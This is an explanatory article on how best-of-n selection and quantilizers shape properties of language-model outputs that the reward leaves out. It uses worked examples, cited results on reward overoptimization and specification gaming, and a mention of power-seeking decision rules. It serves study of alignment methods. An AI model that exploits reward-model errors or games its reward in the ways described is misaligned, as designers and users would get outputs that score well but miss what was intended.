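# How a base model's prior shapes unspecified properties under best-of-n selection

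## Selecting from a model's outputs: the background

Best-of-n selection is a simple way to get better answers from a language model. The user draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. The method needs no further training, and Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as widely used. The score covers only some features of an answer. A test suite for code, for example, checks whether the program works but not how its comments read. Every answer also has some tone, some format and perhaps some slant, which must come from the model that wrote the candidates or from the choice among them.

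### The base model and its prior

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and a random draw picks one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, writes as

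$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The base model is the model that generates the candidates for selection. Its prior is the probability distribution over all the answers it could write to a given prompt, so running the same prompt again may produce a different answer. For example, if the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, and then gives "about" a probability of 0.5 as the second, roughly 30% of its answers will start with "Sorry about".

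Priors differ a lot between models. Lambert gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to continue text, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained as an assistant, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. A checker that looked only for the right name would pass both outputs.

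In everyday usage, "base model" means a model straight from pretraining. Papers on selection use the term more loosely. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) let their "base policy" be a model that has already gone through instruction tuning (training on example answers to requests) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (training towards answers that people prefer). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), the usual "reference policy" is the instruction-tuned model. The reason for starting with a tuned model is often practical. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wanted a model to answer questions by browsing the web, but a model fresh from pretraining did not know the format of the browser's commands, so they first had to train it on recordings of people using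 the browser.

Earlier training has usually shaped the prior before selection begins. Lambert describes instruction tuning as largely about format and preference training as largely about style, and a later score may not measure either.

Sampling settings shape the prior too. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so all n candidates are the same and selection has no effect. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common values. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, reports a higher best temperature, 1.2 to 1.3, for drawing 10 to 100 candidates from the version trained on human feedback.

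### Reward and true quality

The reward is the number used to rank the candidates, and true quality is how well a candidate does what the designer wanted. For a program that sorts lists, the reward might be the share of tests it passes, and true quality is whether it sorts any list a user gives it. A program that stores the expected answers to the tests earns full reward but can't sort any other list.

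Many tasks have no test suite, so researchers train a second model, a reward model, to predict human judgement. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and recorded which one they preferred. The reward model learned to give each summary a number, such that the difference between two numbers predicts the preference:

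$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

If one summary scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these predictions.

True quality is harder to determine. Stiennon and colleagues defined it as their own judgement of how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read the post, but two of the researchers comparing the same summaries agreed only 73% of the time. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The labelers' instructions listed six qualities roughly in order of importance, with the essence of the post first and style last. A property can therefore appear in the instructions and still have only a small influence on the reward.

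Huang and colleagues write the reward as $\hat{r}$ and true quality as $r^*$, which the designer never observes, and measure the gap between them by the average squared error on the base model's own outputs:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\left[(\hat{r}(y) - r^*(y))^2\right].$$

A reward's average error can be small even if the reward is badly wrong about a few rare answers, and choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select the rare ones it overrates. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), selection on grade-school mathematics problems raised the reward steadily as n grew, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization.

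### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

Best-of-n draws n outputs independently from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns the first. The procedure returns that output unedited, so it can make a rare kind of answer common but cannot supply a kind that the base model never produces.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each result. Suppose no two answers have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns $y$ when every draw scores at or below $y$ and at least one draw is $y$ itself, so

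$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Their simplest example amounts to a fair coin with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Best-of-2 returns tails only when both flips come up tails, so it returns heads 75% of the time and tails 25% of the time. Best-of-10 returns tails less than once in a thousand times.

Rejection sampling instead draws outputs from the base model and keeps those whose reward passes a threshold. Lambert illustrates the difference with a worked example that has five prompts and four completions for each. He selects either the best completion for each prompt or the five best overall. Selecting the five best overall gives the same result here as a threshold of 0.7.

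| Prompt | Rewards of the four completions | Best-of-4 keeps | A threshold of 0.7 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | nothing |

Best-of-4 selects the best of four outputs for every prompt, even when all four are poor. The threshold applies the same standard to every prompt, and the fifth prompt gets no answer because none of its outputs meets that standard.

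Filtering outputs with a low threshold has very little effect. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a system that writes out its reasoning before it recommends a product. The researchers first kept any piece of reasoning with a positive score for predictive usefulness, but almost everything passed, so the filter barely changed the training data. Keeping the best of five pieces of reasoning for each case helped much more, because the five often differed widely in usefulness.

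In statistics, "rejection sampling" is an older method for turning draws from one distribution, $p$, into draws from another, $q$. It accepts each draw $x$ with probability $q(x)/(M\,p(x))$, where $M$ is a constant at least as large as any value of $q(x)/p(x)$. For example, keeping every head and, on average, one tail in three turns flips of a fair coin into 75% heads. The threshold rule is the special case where the acceptance probability is one above the bar and zero below it. But many papers use the name for best-of-n, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, and Nakano and colleagues treat the two as synonyms.

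### Measuring the shift: KL divergence

Selection turns one distribution over answers into another. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the new distribution $P$ has moved from the old one $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and zero means no change. For the coin under best-of-2, the sum is $0.75 \log 1.5 + 0.25 \log 0.5$, or about 0.13 nats. The sum never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, for any number of flips, because selection can at most turn an even split into all heads.

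For years researchers used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula gives 0.19 for the coin at n = 2, which is too high, but it is close to the true value when the base model rarely writes the same answer twice, as with long texts. Stiennon and colleagues used it to put best-of-8 at 1.2 nats from the base model, best-of-64 at 3.2 and best-of-512 at 5.2. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats. Four of the six models they trained by reinforcement learning had moved further than best-of-512, and one had moved 19 nats.

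The figure measures the size of the shift but not its direction. A shift of 3.2 nats could consist entirely of better facts, or partly of a change in manner that happened to accompany them.

### Uses, early and current

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n in 2020 to pick summaries. A year later, Nakano and colleagues applied it to answers drawn from the web, and people preferred the best of 64 answers to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time. Meta then used best-of-n to make training data for *Llama 2*. It sampled several outputs per prompt from its largest chat model, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained both that model and the smaller ones on the selected outputs.

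Both uses continue. When a model answers a user, selection reranks the candidates before the user sees any of them, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often rely on related techniques. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) let a model with 7 billion parameters make eight attempts at each programming task and used tests to choose among them. It essentially matched a 32-billion-parameter model on one benchmark and beat it on three others, using about a quarter of the memory. Repeated attempts can replace a larger model only where the smaller one writes correct programs often enough for one to turn up in a modest number of tries.

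More elaborate systems make selection part of a larger search. *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes how the MiniMax-M3 model writes a population of candidate proofs, checks and repairs them, and returns the winner of a tournament. The model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, above the human threshold for a gold medal. Because the same model writes and judges the proofs, its habits can affect both steps.

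The other use is to choose data for further training. In the recipe Lambert describes, developers generate completions from the current model, often 10 to 30 or more per prompt, rank them with a reward model, and train the current model on the top ones. The training data therefore includes whatever style those completions happen to have, as well as the qualities that ranked them highly.

### Mild optimization

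Other researchers see limited selection as desirable in itself. In a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor and three co-authors (2016) imagine a system that is told to make 1,000 paperclips and spends every resource it can reach on making sure there really are 1,000. They want systems that do mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough, with high enough probability, and then stopping. They mention chess programs that search fewer moves ahead so that a human opponent can enjoy the game.

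Asking a system for a "good enough" result does not ensure that it picks a modest plan. The Alignment Forum's entry *soft optimizer* uses the example of painting one car pink. If the system may adopt any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, an extravagant plan with a 99.999999% chance also qualifies, and the rule does not favour the modest plan over it. Something else has to determine which acceptable plan the system picks. One proposal, the quantilizer, uses a trusted distribution for this and picks at random from its top fraction.

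Best-of-n has some of the same character. Stiennon and colleagues call it "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". An answer that the base model writes once in a million draws has at most a 64-in-a-million chance of appearing among 64 candidates, whatever its reward. But a large enough n would remove this mildness. Taylor and co-authors similarly remarked that many AI systems of their day were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder.

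### A reply to a customer

In a hypothetical online shop, a customer asks why a parcel is late. The base model drafts sixteen replies. A checker compares each with the order record and gives it one point if the carrier, delivery date and refund terms are all correct. Several drafts earn the point, and the shop sends one of them at random.

Some of the sixteen drafts are warm and apologetic, some are curt, and one makes a joke about the weather. The reward does not measure these differences. Liu and colleagues observe that checkable rewards of this sort do not directly encode tone or style. If the model writes warm drafts seven times in ten, and tone is unrelated to accuracy, the customer has a 70% chance of a warm reply. But warm drafts may also run longer and state more facts, with more chances to get one wrong. The accuracy check would then favour curt drafts, even though nobody asked for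 curtness.

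## What an unspecified property is, and how to divide the credit for it

A side property is a feature of an answer that the reward does not measure, or that its designers did not mean it to measure. Warmth, length and jokes are side properties for the online shop's accuracy checker. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) calls these "off-target attributes" and uses length as its main example.

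The definition depends on what the designers intended, so a property can meet it whether or not selection will change that property. For example, designers can leave length out of a reward that still gives long answers higher scores. Predicting the effect of selection requires comparing the rewards of answers with and without the property.

### Independent, correlated, required or incompatible

For a single prompt and a yes-or-no property, such as whether an answer is warm, the base rate $p$ is the share of the base model's answers that have the property. A cut-off, such as "longer than 100 words", turns a graded property like length into a yes-or-no one.

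If warm and curt drafts have the same distribution of rewards, warmth is independent of reward, so the warm share of selected drafts stays at $p$ however many drafts the shop compares.

A property is correlated with the reward if the two spreads differ but overlap. Warmth is correlated in this way if the shop's warm drafts contain more errors on average but many are still accurate. Selection then lowers the share of warm drafts.

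Some properties are required for a high reward, and others are incompatible with it. A five-word reply can't state the carrier, the date and the refund terms, so a reply must be longer than that to earn the point. The checker has no rule about length, but selecting on its score still excludes every reply of five words or fewer, provided that the model writes some replies that earn the point.

Which of these relations holds depends partly on the base model. One model's warm drafts might ramble and get dates wrong, while another model might be equally accurate in both tones. With the same checker, warmth would be correlated with the reward for the first model and independent of it for the second.

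### The best-of-n distribution

Let $F(r)$ be the share of the base model's answers with a reward of $r$ or less, and suppose that no two answers have the same reward. An answer $y$ wins if it is one of the $n$ draws and the other $n-1$ all score lower. It can be any of the $n$ draws, and each of the others scores lower with probability $F(r(y))$. Writing $\pi(y)$ for the base probability, this gives

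$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = n\,F(r(y))^{\,n-1}\,\pi(y).$$

Strictly, this is a density for a continuous range of answers. For a finite list, Beirami and colleagues proved the exact formula, which is a difference of two $n$th powers. Gui and colleagues show that the two formulas are nearly equal when each individual answer is improbable, which is the case for long texts.

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the same weight from ranks. It replaces each reward with its rank among the base model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random draw's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so all $n$ draws fall below rank $u$ with probability $u^n$. The derivative, $nu^{n-1}$, is the weight that best-of-n gives to an answer of rank $u$.

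With n = 10, the best answer becomes ten times as likely as before, an answer at the 90th percentile about 3.9 times as likely, and the median answer about one-fiftieth as likely. Answers above roughly the 77th percentile gain probability, and the rest lose it.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. As Sriraman and Block note, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the result, and neither does any other rescaling that keeps the order. A designer therefore can't reduce side effects by shrinking the reward scale.

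### What selection leaves alone

The weight $nF(r(y))^{n-1}$ depends only on the answer's reward, so two answers with the same reward get the same weight. If the base model writes one of them three times as often as the other, best-of-n also returns it three times as often. Selection changes how often each reward level appears, but not the relative frequencies of the answers within a level.

Because the derivation assumed no ties, "the same reward" means a band of rewards so narrow that $F$ hardly changes across it. When rewards do tie, the result is exact as long as the system breaks ties at random. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines best-of-n this way. The tied candidates are all independent draws from the base model's answers at that reward, so a random pick among them is another such draw.

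Gui and colleagues place best-of-n in a wider class of methods that multiply the base probability by some function of the reward. The invariance holds for the whole class, which also includes filtering by a reward threshold, where the multiplier is a constant above the threshold and zero below it.

This gives a formula for the final rate of any side property. Let $s(u)$ be the share of the base model's answers at rank $u$ that have the property. Then

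$$p = \int_0^1 s(u)\,du, \qquad p_n = \int_0^1 s(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $p_n$ is the rate after best-of-n. Both are averages of the same shares. The base rate counts all ranks equally, and the final rate gives more weight to the high ones.

Suppose the shop replaces its pass-or-fail checker with a finer accuracy score, and the model's more accurate drafts are less often warm. The winning draft's rank falls between $a$ and $b$ with probability $b^n - a^n$.

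| Accuracy score | Share of all drafts | Warm drafts in this band | Chance that the best of four comes from this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 25% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Second quarter | 25% | 80% | 5.9% |
| Third quarter | 25% | 70% | 25.4% |
| Top quarter | 25% | 40% | 68.4% |

An unselected reply is warm 70% of the time, the best of four 50%, and the best of sixteen 40%. If tone is unrelated to accuracy within the top quarter, the share stays at 40% beyond sixteen drafts, however many the shop compares. Selecting for accuracy causes the fall from 70%, but the share stops at 40% rather than 10% because of how the model writes when it gets the facts right.

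The change, $p_n - p$, equals the covariance between an answer's weight and whether it has the property. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) applies the same identity to choosing training examples. Random choice preserves the expected mix, and any other rule shifts the properties its weights correlate with. In the paper's data, a selector that favoured quality over-represented long answers by a factor of 1.68 and hedged answers by only 1.09.

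Developers can estimate $p_n$ without running the selection again. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, gives a method for true quality that works equally well for any property that someone can label. Draw $N$ answers from the base model, rank them from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), and set $a_k$ to 1 if the answer ranked $k$ has the property and 0 otherwise. The answer ranked $k$ wins in every group of $n$ that consists of itself and $n-1$ lower-ranked answers, so

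$$\hat{p}_n = \sum_{k=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, a_k.$$

With four drafts and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If only the second-best draft is curt, the estimated warm share is 67%, compared with 75% before selection. Four drafts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but one set of a few hundred labelled drafts can be used for every n smaller than the set.

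### Odds and the pass-rate ratio

For a threshold the arithmetic is simpler. Of all the base model's answers, a share $p \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{with})$ have the property and pass, and a share $(1-p) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{without})$ lack it and pass. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{final odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{with})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{without})}.$$

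The second factor is the pass-rate ratio. Suppose 70% of drafts are warm and the rest are curt, so the prior odds are 7 to 3. If 40% of warm drafts and 60% of curt drafts pass, the ratio is 2/3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives final odds of 14 to 9, so 61% of the passing drafts are warm. The same rule applies to best-of-n if each group's average weight replaces its pass rate.

Odds are a better unit than percentages for dividing the credit, because the same pass-rate ratio changes the percentage by different amounts depending on the starting rate. A ratio of 10 raises a 1% property to 9% and a 50% property to 91%. A property that starts at 1% needs a ratio of 99 to reach even odds. In log odds, the contributions of the prior and the threshold add. For the warm drafts, the prior contributes +0.85 and the threshold −0.41, so the total is +0.44 and the odds still favour warmth.

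The split is imperfect because the pass-rate ratio depends on the base model's answers as well as the reward. A new base model can therefore change both the ratio and the prior odds. If its warm drafts contain fewer mistakes, the ratio moves towards 1 even though the checker is unchanged.

A strict bar doesn't imply a large ratio either. According to OpenAI's post, the KL divergence of a pass-or-fail rule is minus the logarithm of the overall pass rate. A bar that one answer in a thousand clears therefore moves the distribution by 6.9 nats, more than best-of-512 does. If warm and curt drafts clear it at the same rate, 70% of the survivors are still warm. The ratio can also change as the bar rises, depending on which group has more of the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) makes this comparison between correct and incorrect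 answers.

The analysis so far concerns a single prompt. Sriraman and Block also fix the prompt and average over prompts at the end, which is safe for best-of-n because every prompt still gets one answer, but not for a threshold across many prompts. Suppose half of the shop's customers ask simple questions, for which 20% of drafts are formal and 90% pass, and half ask about customs disputes, for which 80% are formal and 10% pass. Suppose also that formality has no effect on passing for either kind of question. Half of all drafts are formal, but only 26% of the passing drafts are, because most of the drafts about customs fail. Someone who saw only the pooled figures might conclude that the checker penalizes formality.

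### The most that selection can do

Best-of-n returns one of its $n$ candidates. If none of them has the property, the result can't have it, and that happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. If all of them have it, the result must have it, and that happens with probability $p^n$. So for any reward,

$$p^n \;\le\; p_n \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np.$$

The last step holds because the chance that at least one candidate has the property can't exceed the expected number of candidates that have it. With two or more candidates and $p > 0$, the upper limit is below $np$.

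A reward reaches the upper limit if it ranks every answer with the property above every answer without it, and the lower limit if it does the reverse. In Beirami and colleagues' fair-coin example, heads reaches the upper limit and tails reaches the lower.

For a property that the base model shows in 1% of its answers, the limits are as follows.

| n | Lowest possible rate | Rate if independent of the reward | Highest possible rate | np |
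|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{-20}$ | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | $10^{-200}$ | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | $10^{-2000}$ | 1% | 99.996% | 1,000% |

When the base rate is 1% and there are ten candidates, even a reward that favours the property above everything else leaves it in fewer than one answer in ten. The property can't reach half of the answers with fewer than 69 candidates. With a thousand candidates, the base rate puts practically no limit on the result.

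The same figures apply in reverse to common habits. If the base model is polite in 99% of its answers, then at least 90.4% of best-of-10 answers are polite, even if the reward is higher for rude answers. The minimum falls to 36.6% for best-of-100 and 0.004% for best-of-1,000. These are worst cases, and a reward that correlates only weakly with politeness would reduce politeness far less.

Selection by threshold has no comparable ceiling if the system keeps drawing until an answer passes. When only answers with the property can pass, every accepted answer has it, however small $p$ is, though a smaller $p$ means more draws on average.

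### Three hard cases

*A property that nobody thought of.* The formulas hold for every property, listed or not. A year from now, the shop may notice that its replies often use the customer's first name. If it has kept the candidates and their scores, it can label which candidates use the name and estimate how selection changed the rate. Until someone checks, the shop has no grounds for assuming that the property is independent of the reward, and exact independence is probably rare.

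A check at one value of n may also mislead about another. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, whose base probabilities, from lowest score to highest, are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. If only the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring outputs use a first name, the base rate of first names is 50.5%. Best-of-10 reduces it to 5%, since the lowest-scoring output is almost never selected and the highest-scoring one is rarely sampled. A developer who tested only n = 10 would therefore expect first names to disappear, but best-of-1,000 raises their rate to 99.3%.

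OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real example of a reward favouring a property by accident. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. When staff compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", this reward tended to score the ones with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Although creature words were correlated with the reward, they were still a side property, because nobody had meant to reward them.

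Selection makes creature words more common whether the reward responds to the word "goblin" itself or to a playfulness that happens to come with goblins. OpenAI's case involved reinforcement learning, however, and the habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. Best-of-n can't produce that spread by itself, because choosing among the answers to one prompt doesn't change the model's answers to other prompts.

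If a property's base rate is zero, both limits are zero, and no amount of selection can produce the property. True zeros are uncommon, though. Wahi points out that a language model normally gives some positive probability to every finite sequence of allowed tokens, unless the decoding settings forbid some of them. Still, if the base rate is one in a trillion, the shop will practically never see the property, even with best-of-1,000.

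A more common mistake is to treat a property as absent because it doesn't appear in a sample. If the true base rate is 1%, a developer who reads 300 answers has about a 5% chance of seeing no instance. At the same base rate, best-of-100 could return the property in up to 63% of its answers.

### When the result fails

The invariance within a reward level requires a selection rule that looks only at the reward. Some variants of best-of-n use more than that. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, study several, which aim to keep the system from exploiting errors in the reward. One subtracts a KL penalty from each candidate's score. For a single answer the penalty comes to $-\beta \log \pi(y)$, where $\beta$ sets its strength, so the system picks the candidate with the highest value of

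$$r(y) + \beta \log \pi(y).$$

If two candidates have equal rewards but the base model is about 22,000 times as likely to write one as the other, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the likelier one scores one point higher. Likely answers already turn up more often among the candidates, and this rule favours them again. It also tends to favour short answers, because each extra token usually lowers the probability of the whole text. Another variant accounts directly for sentence length, and in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments it did as well as the more complicated rules or better.

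The result holds for both of these rules if we treat the adjusted score as the reward. The mix of answers then stays fixed within each level of the adjusted score, but not within each level of the original score. Likewise, a system that breaks ties by picking the shortest candidate is using length as part of its score.

A third variant can't be repaired this way. It penalizes candidates that are unlike the others in their batch, as measured by a numerical text-similarity score. The same answer can score well in one batch and badly in another, so there is no fixed ranking of answers and no function $F$. The penalty will tend to favor answers in the model's usual style.

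The limits $p^n$ and $1-(1-p)^n$ still hold under all of these changes, because each rule returns one of $n$ independent draws. They can fail if the draws are not independent. Suppose the shop asks the model for ten different replies in a single prompt, and exactly one of the ten always contains a joke. Each reply has a 10% chance of being the joke. Ten independent draws would include at least one joke 65% of the time, but this batch always includes one, so a checker that happens to favor jokes would send one to every customer.

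## Quantilizers: limited optimization from a trusted distribution

Best-of-n can make a property at most n times as common as it was in the base model. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a safety proposal on a similar cap. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, motivates it with the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. The system's utility function, which corresponds to the reward in best-of-n, leaves out crashes, so a plan that causes one is ranked only by its profit. Taylor proposed starting from a distribution that people already trust, such as the behavior of human traders, and limiting how far the profit ranking can move the system from it.

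### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer needs a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, a utility function $U$ that ranks them, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution:

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cut-off} \\ \text{whatever probability remains} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cut-off} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it.} \end{cases}$$

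The fraction is a share of probability, not of the number of actions, so a thousand strange plans that people almost never choose may take up very little of the top tenth. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions to which the base distribution gives some probability. In between, it amounts to rejection sampling with the threshold set at a percentile.

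Suppose human traders hold an index fund 60% of the time (for an expected profit of \$1,000), rebalance monthly 30% of the time (\$2,000), and trade on earnings reports 9.9% of the time (\$4,000). The other 0.1% of the time, they flood the market with false orders, which earns \$50,000 but sets off a crash that costs other people \$100,000, a loss the utility function leaves out because it counts only the profit.

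| Rule | Chance of false orders | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost | Profit minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate (q = 1) | 0.1% | \$1,646 | \$100 | \$1,546 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.1 | 1% | \$4,460 | \$1,000 | \$3,460 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.01 | 10% | \$8,600 | \$10,000 | −\$1,400 |
| Maximize | 100% | \$50,000 | \$100,000 | −\$50,000 |

Some selection helps here, because trading on earnings reports is both harmless and better than what people usually do, but stronger selection mostly causes more crashes.

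### What Taylor proved

Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the utility function leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. A quantilizer never takes an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The proof doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful. The trading example reaches the limit because all the hidden cost falls on the plan with the highest profit.

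Taylor also showed that no rule can exceed the cap and still give the same guarantee. Suppose a rule takes some action $a^*$ more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution, and that action carries all the hidden cost, with $c(a^*) = 1/\gamma(a^*)$. The expected cost is then 1 under the base distribution and more than $1/q$ under the rule. A designer who doesn't know which actions are costly therefore has to limit the increase for every action. A maximizer has no such limit. If it chooses an action that people take once in a billion times, its expected cost can be a billion times theirs.

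The problem also affects some rules that look cautious. Carey (2019) observes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a system that maximizes a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour still selects a single action. In a continuous space of actions, that action has a base probability of zero, and its hidden harm has no bound.

A system gains the most utility under the cap by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then doing the same for the next action, and so on, until it has assigned all the probability. This procedure is quantilization, so no other rule under the same cap gains more utility.

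In *Another view of quantilizers*, a January 2016 post, Taylor derived the same rule from errors in the utility function. Taylor assumed that the utility function doesn't overestimate true value by much on average over the base distribution. Like a limit on a reward model's average error, this allows a large error on a rare action. If an adversary sets the true values within that limit, and the system may decline to act, the best policy is to quantilize for some q and to act only when the guaranteed value is positive.

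### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

As with properties, best-of-n can make any single answer at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. Taylor's cost bound therefore holds for best-of-n with n in place of $1/q$, whatever reward is used to select the answer.

A quantilizer with q = 1/n, like best-of-n, multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. The quantilizer applies that full factor to every answer in the top 1/n, while best-of-n reaches it only at the very top and leaves some probability on answers below the top 1/n. The average reward percentile is $n/(n+1)$ for best-of-n and $1 - 1/(2n)$ for the quantilizer.

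| | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | tenfold | tenfold |
| Mean reward percentile | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the result comes from the top tenth | 65% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 1.4 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Highest possible rate of a property with a 1% base rate | 9.6% | 10% |
| Lowest possible rate of a property with a 90% base rate | 35% | 0% |

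A quantilizer could match the mean percentile of best-of-10 while raising no answer's probability more than 5.5-fold, whereas best-of-10 can raise it up to tenfold. The quantilizer is therefore better by Taylor's standard, which limits the largest such increase. It is worse by KL divergence, at 1.7 nats from the base model compared with 1.4 for best-of-10.

The last row of the table matters most for side properties. Taylor's cap limits how common a property can become but not how rare it can become. If nine in ten of a model's answers are polite and the top tenth by reward are the rude ones, a 0.1-quantilizer never gives a polite answer. Best-of-10 still gives one whenever all ten candidates are polite.

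A developer can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing 100 answers and returning a random one of the best ten. Each draw then has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the tenfold cap holds exactly, and the mean percentile rises to about 0.946. This method requires ten times as many draws as best-of-10.

### A base distribution that is safe

Taylor's theorems compare a quantilizer with its base distribution. To conclude that the quantilizer is safe in absolute terms, a designer must also assume that the base distribution is safe, that hidden costs under it are small on average, and that mild selection is enough for the task.

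A quantilizer's protection against harmful plans comes mostly from its base distribution. MIRI gives the example of a system built to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. If that plan is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer seldom adopts it, however well it scores. An old objection to systems that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer and hand over the job. A quantilizer rarely does so, for the same reason, if delegating to a maximizer is rare in the base distribution.

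Random selection gives no such protection without a trusted base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) formally treats quantilizers as one of a family of decision rules that tend to seek power. The base distribution it uses for them is uniform over the available options, so it contains no information about what people consider normal.

Nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution for complicated work, as Adam Jermyn (2022) notes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The natural substitute is a language model trained on human text and prompted to continue as a good person who wants to do the task. But the model might continue as someone who only believes they are good, which fits the prompt equally well. The model can also be too accurate. If it predicted one person almost perfectly, it would put nearly all its probability on one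 action, and a quantilizer would have almost nothing to choose from.

One commenter on the post replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of optimizer, not to make a generative model safer, and that they are meant for cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The reply describes the theorems fairly, but it concedes Jermyn's objection. The same commenter thought that an unsafe training distribution was a more serious problem than the filtering. Best-of-n uses the base model's output as the trusted distribution, whether or not that output is safe.

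### A limit on hidden costs

The bound multiplies the base distribution's hidden cost by up to $1/q$, so that cost has to be small to begin with. Carey asks what else a designer must assume, using a framework called the robust reward problem. It splits true performance into the explicit reward $U$ and an implicit reward $I$, which covers everything the designer cares about but did not write down:

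$$U^*(a) = U(a) + I(a).$$

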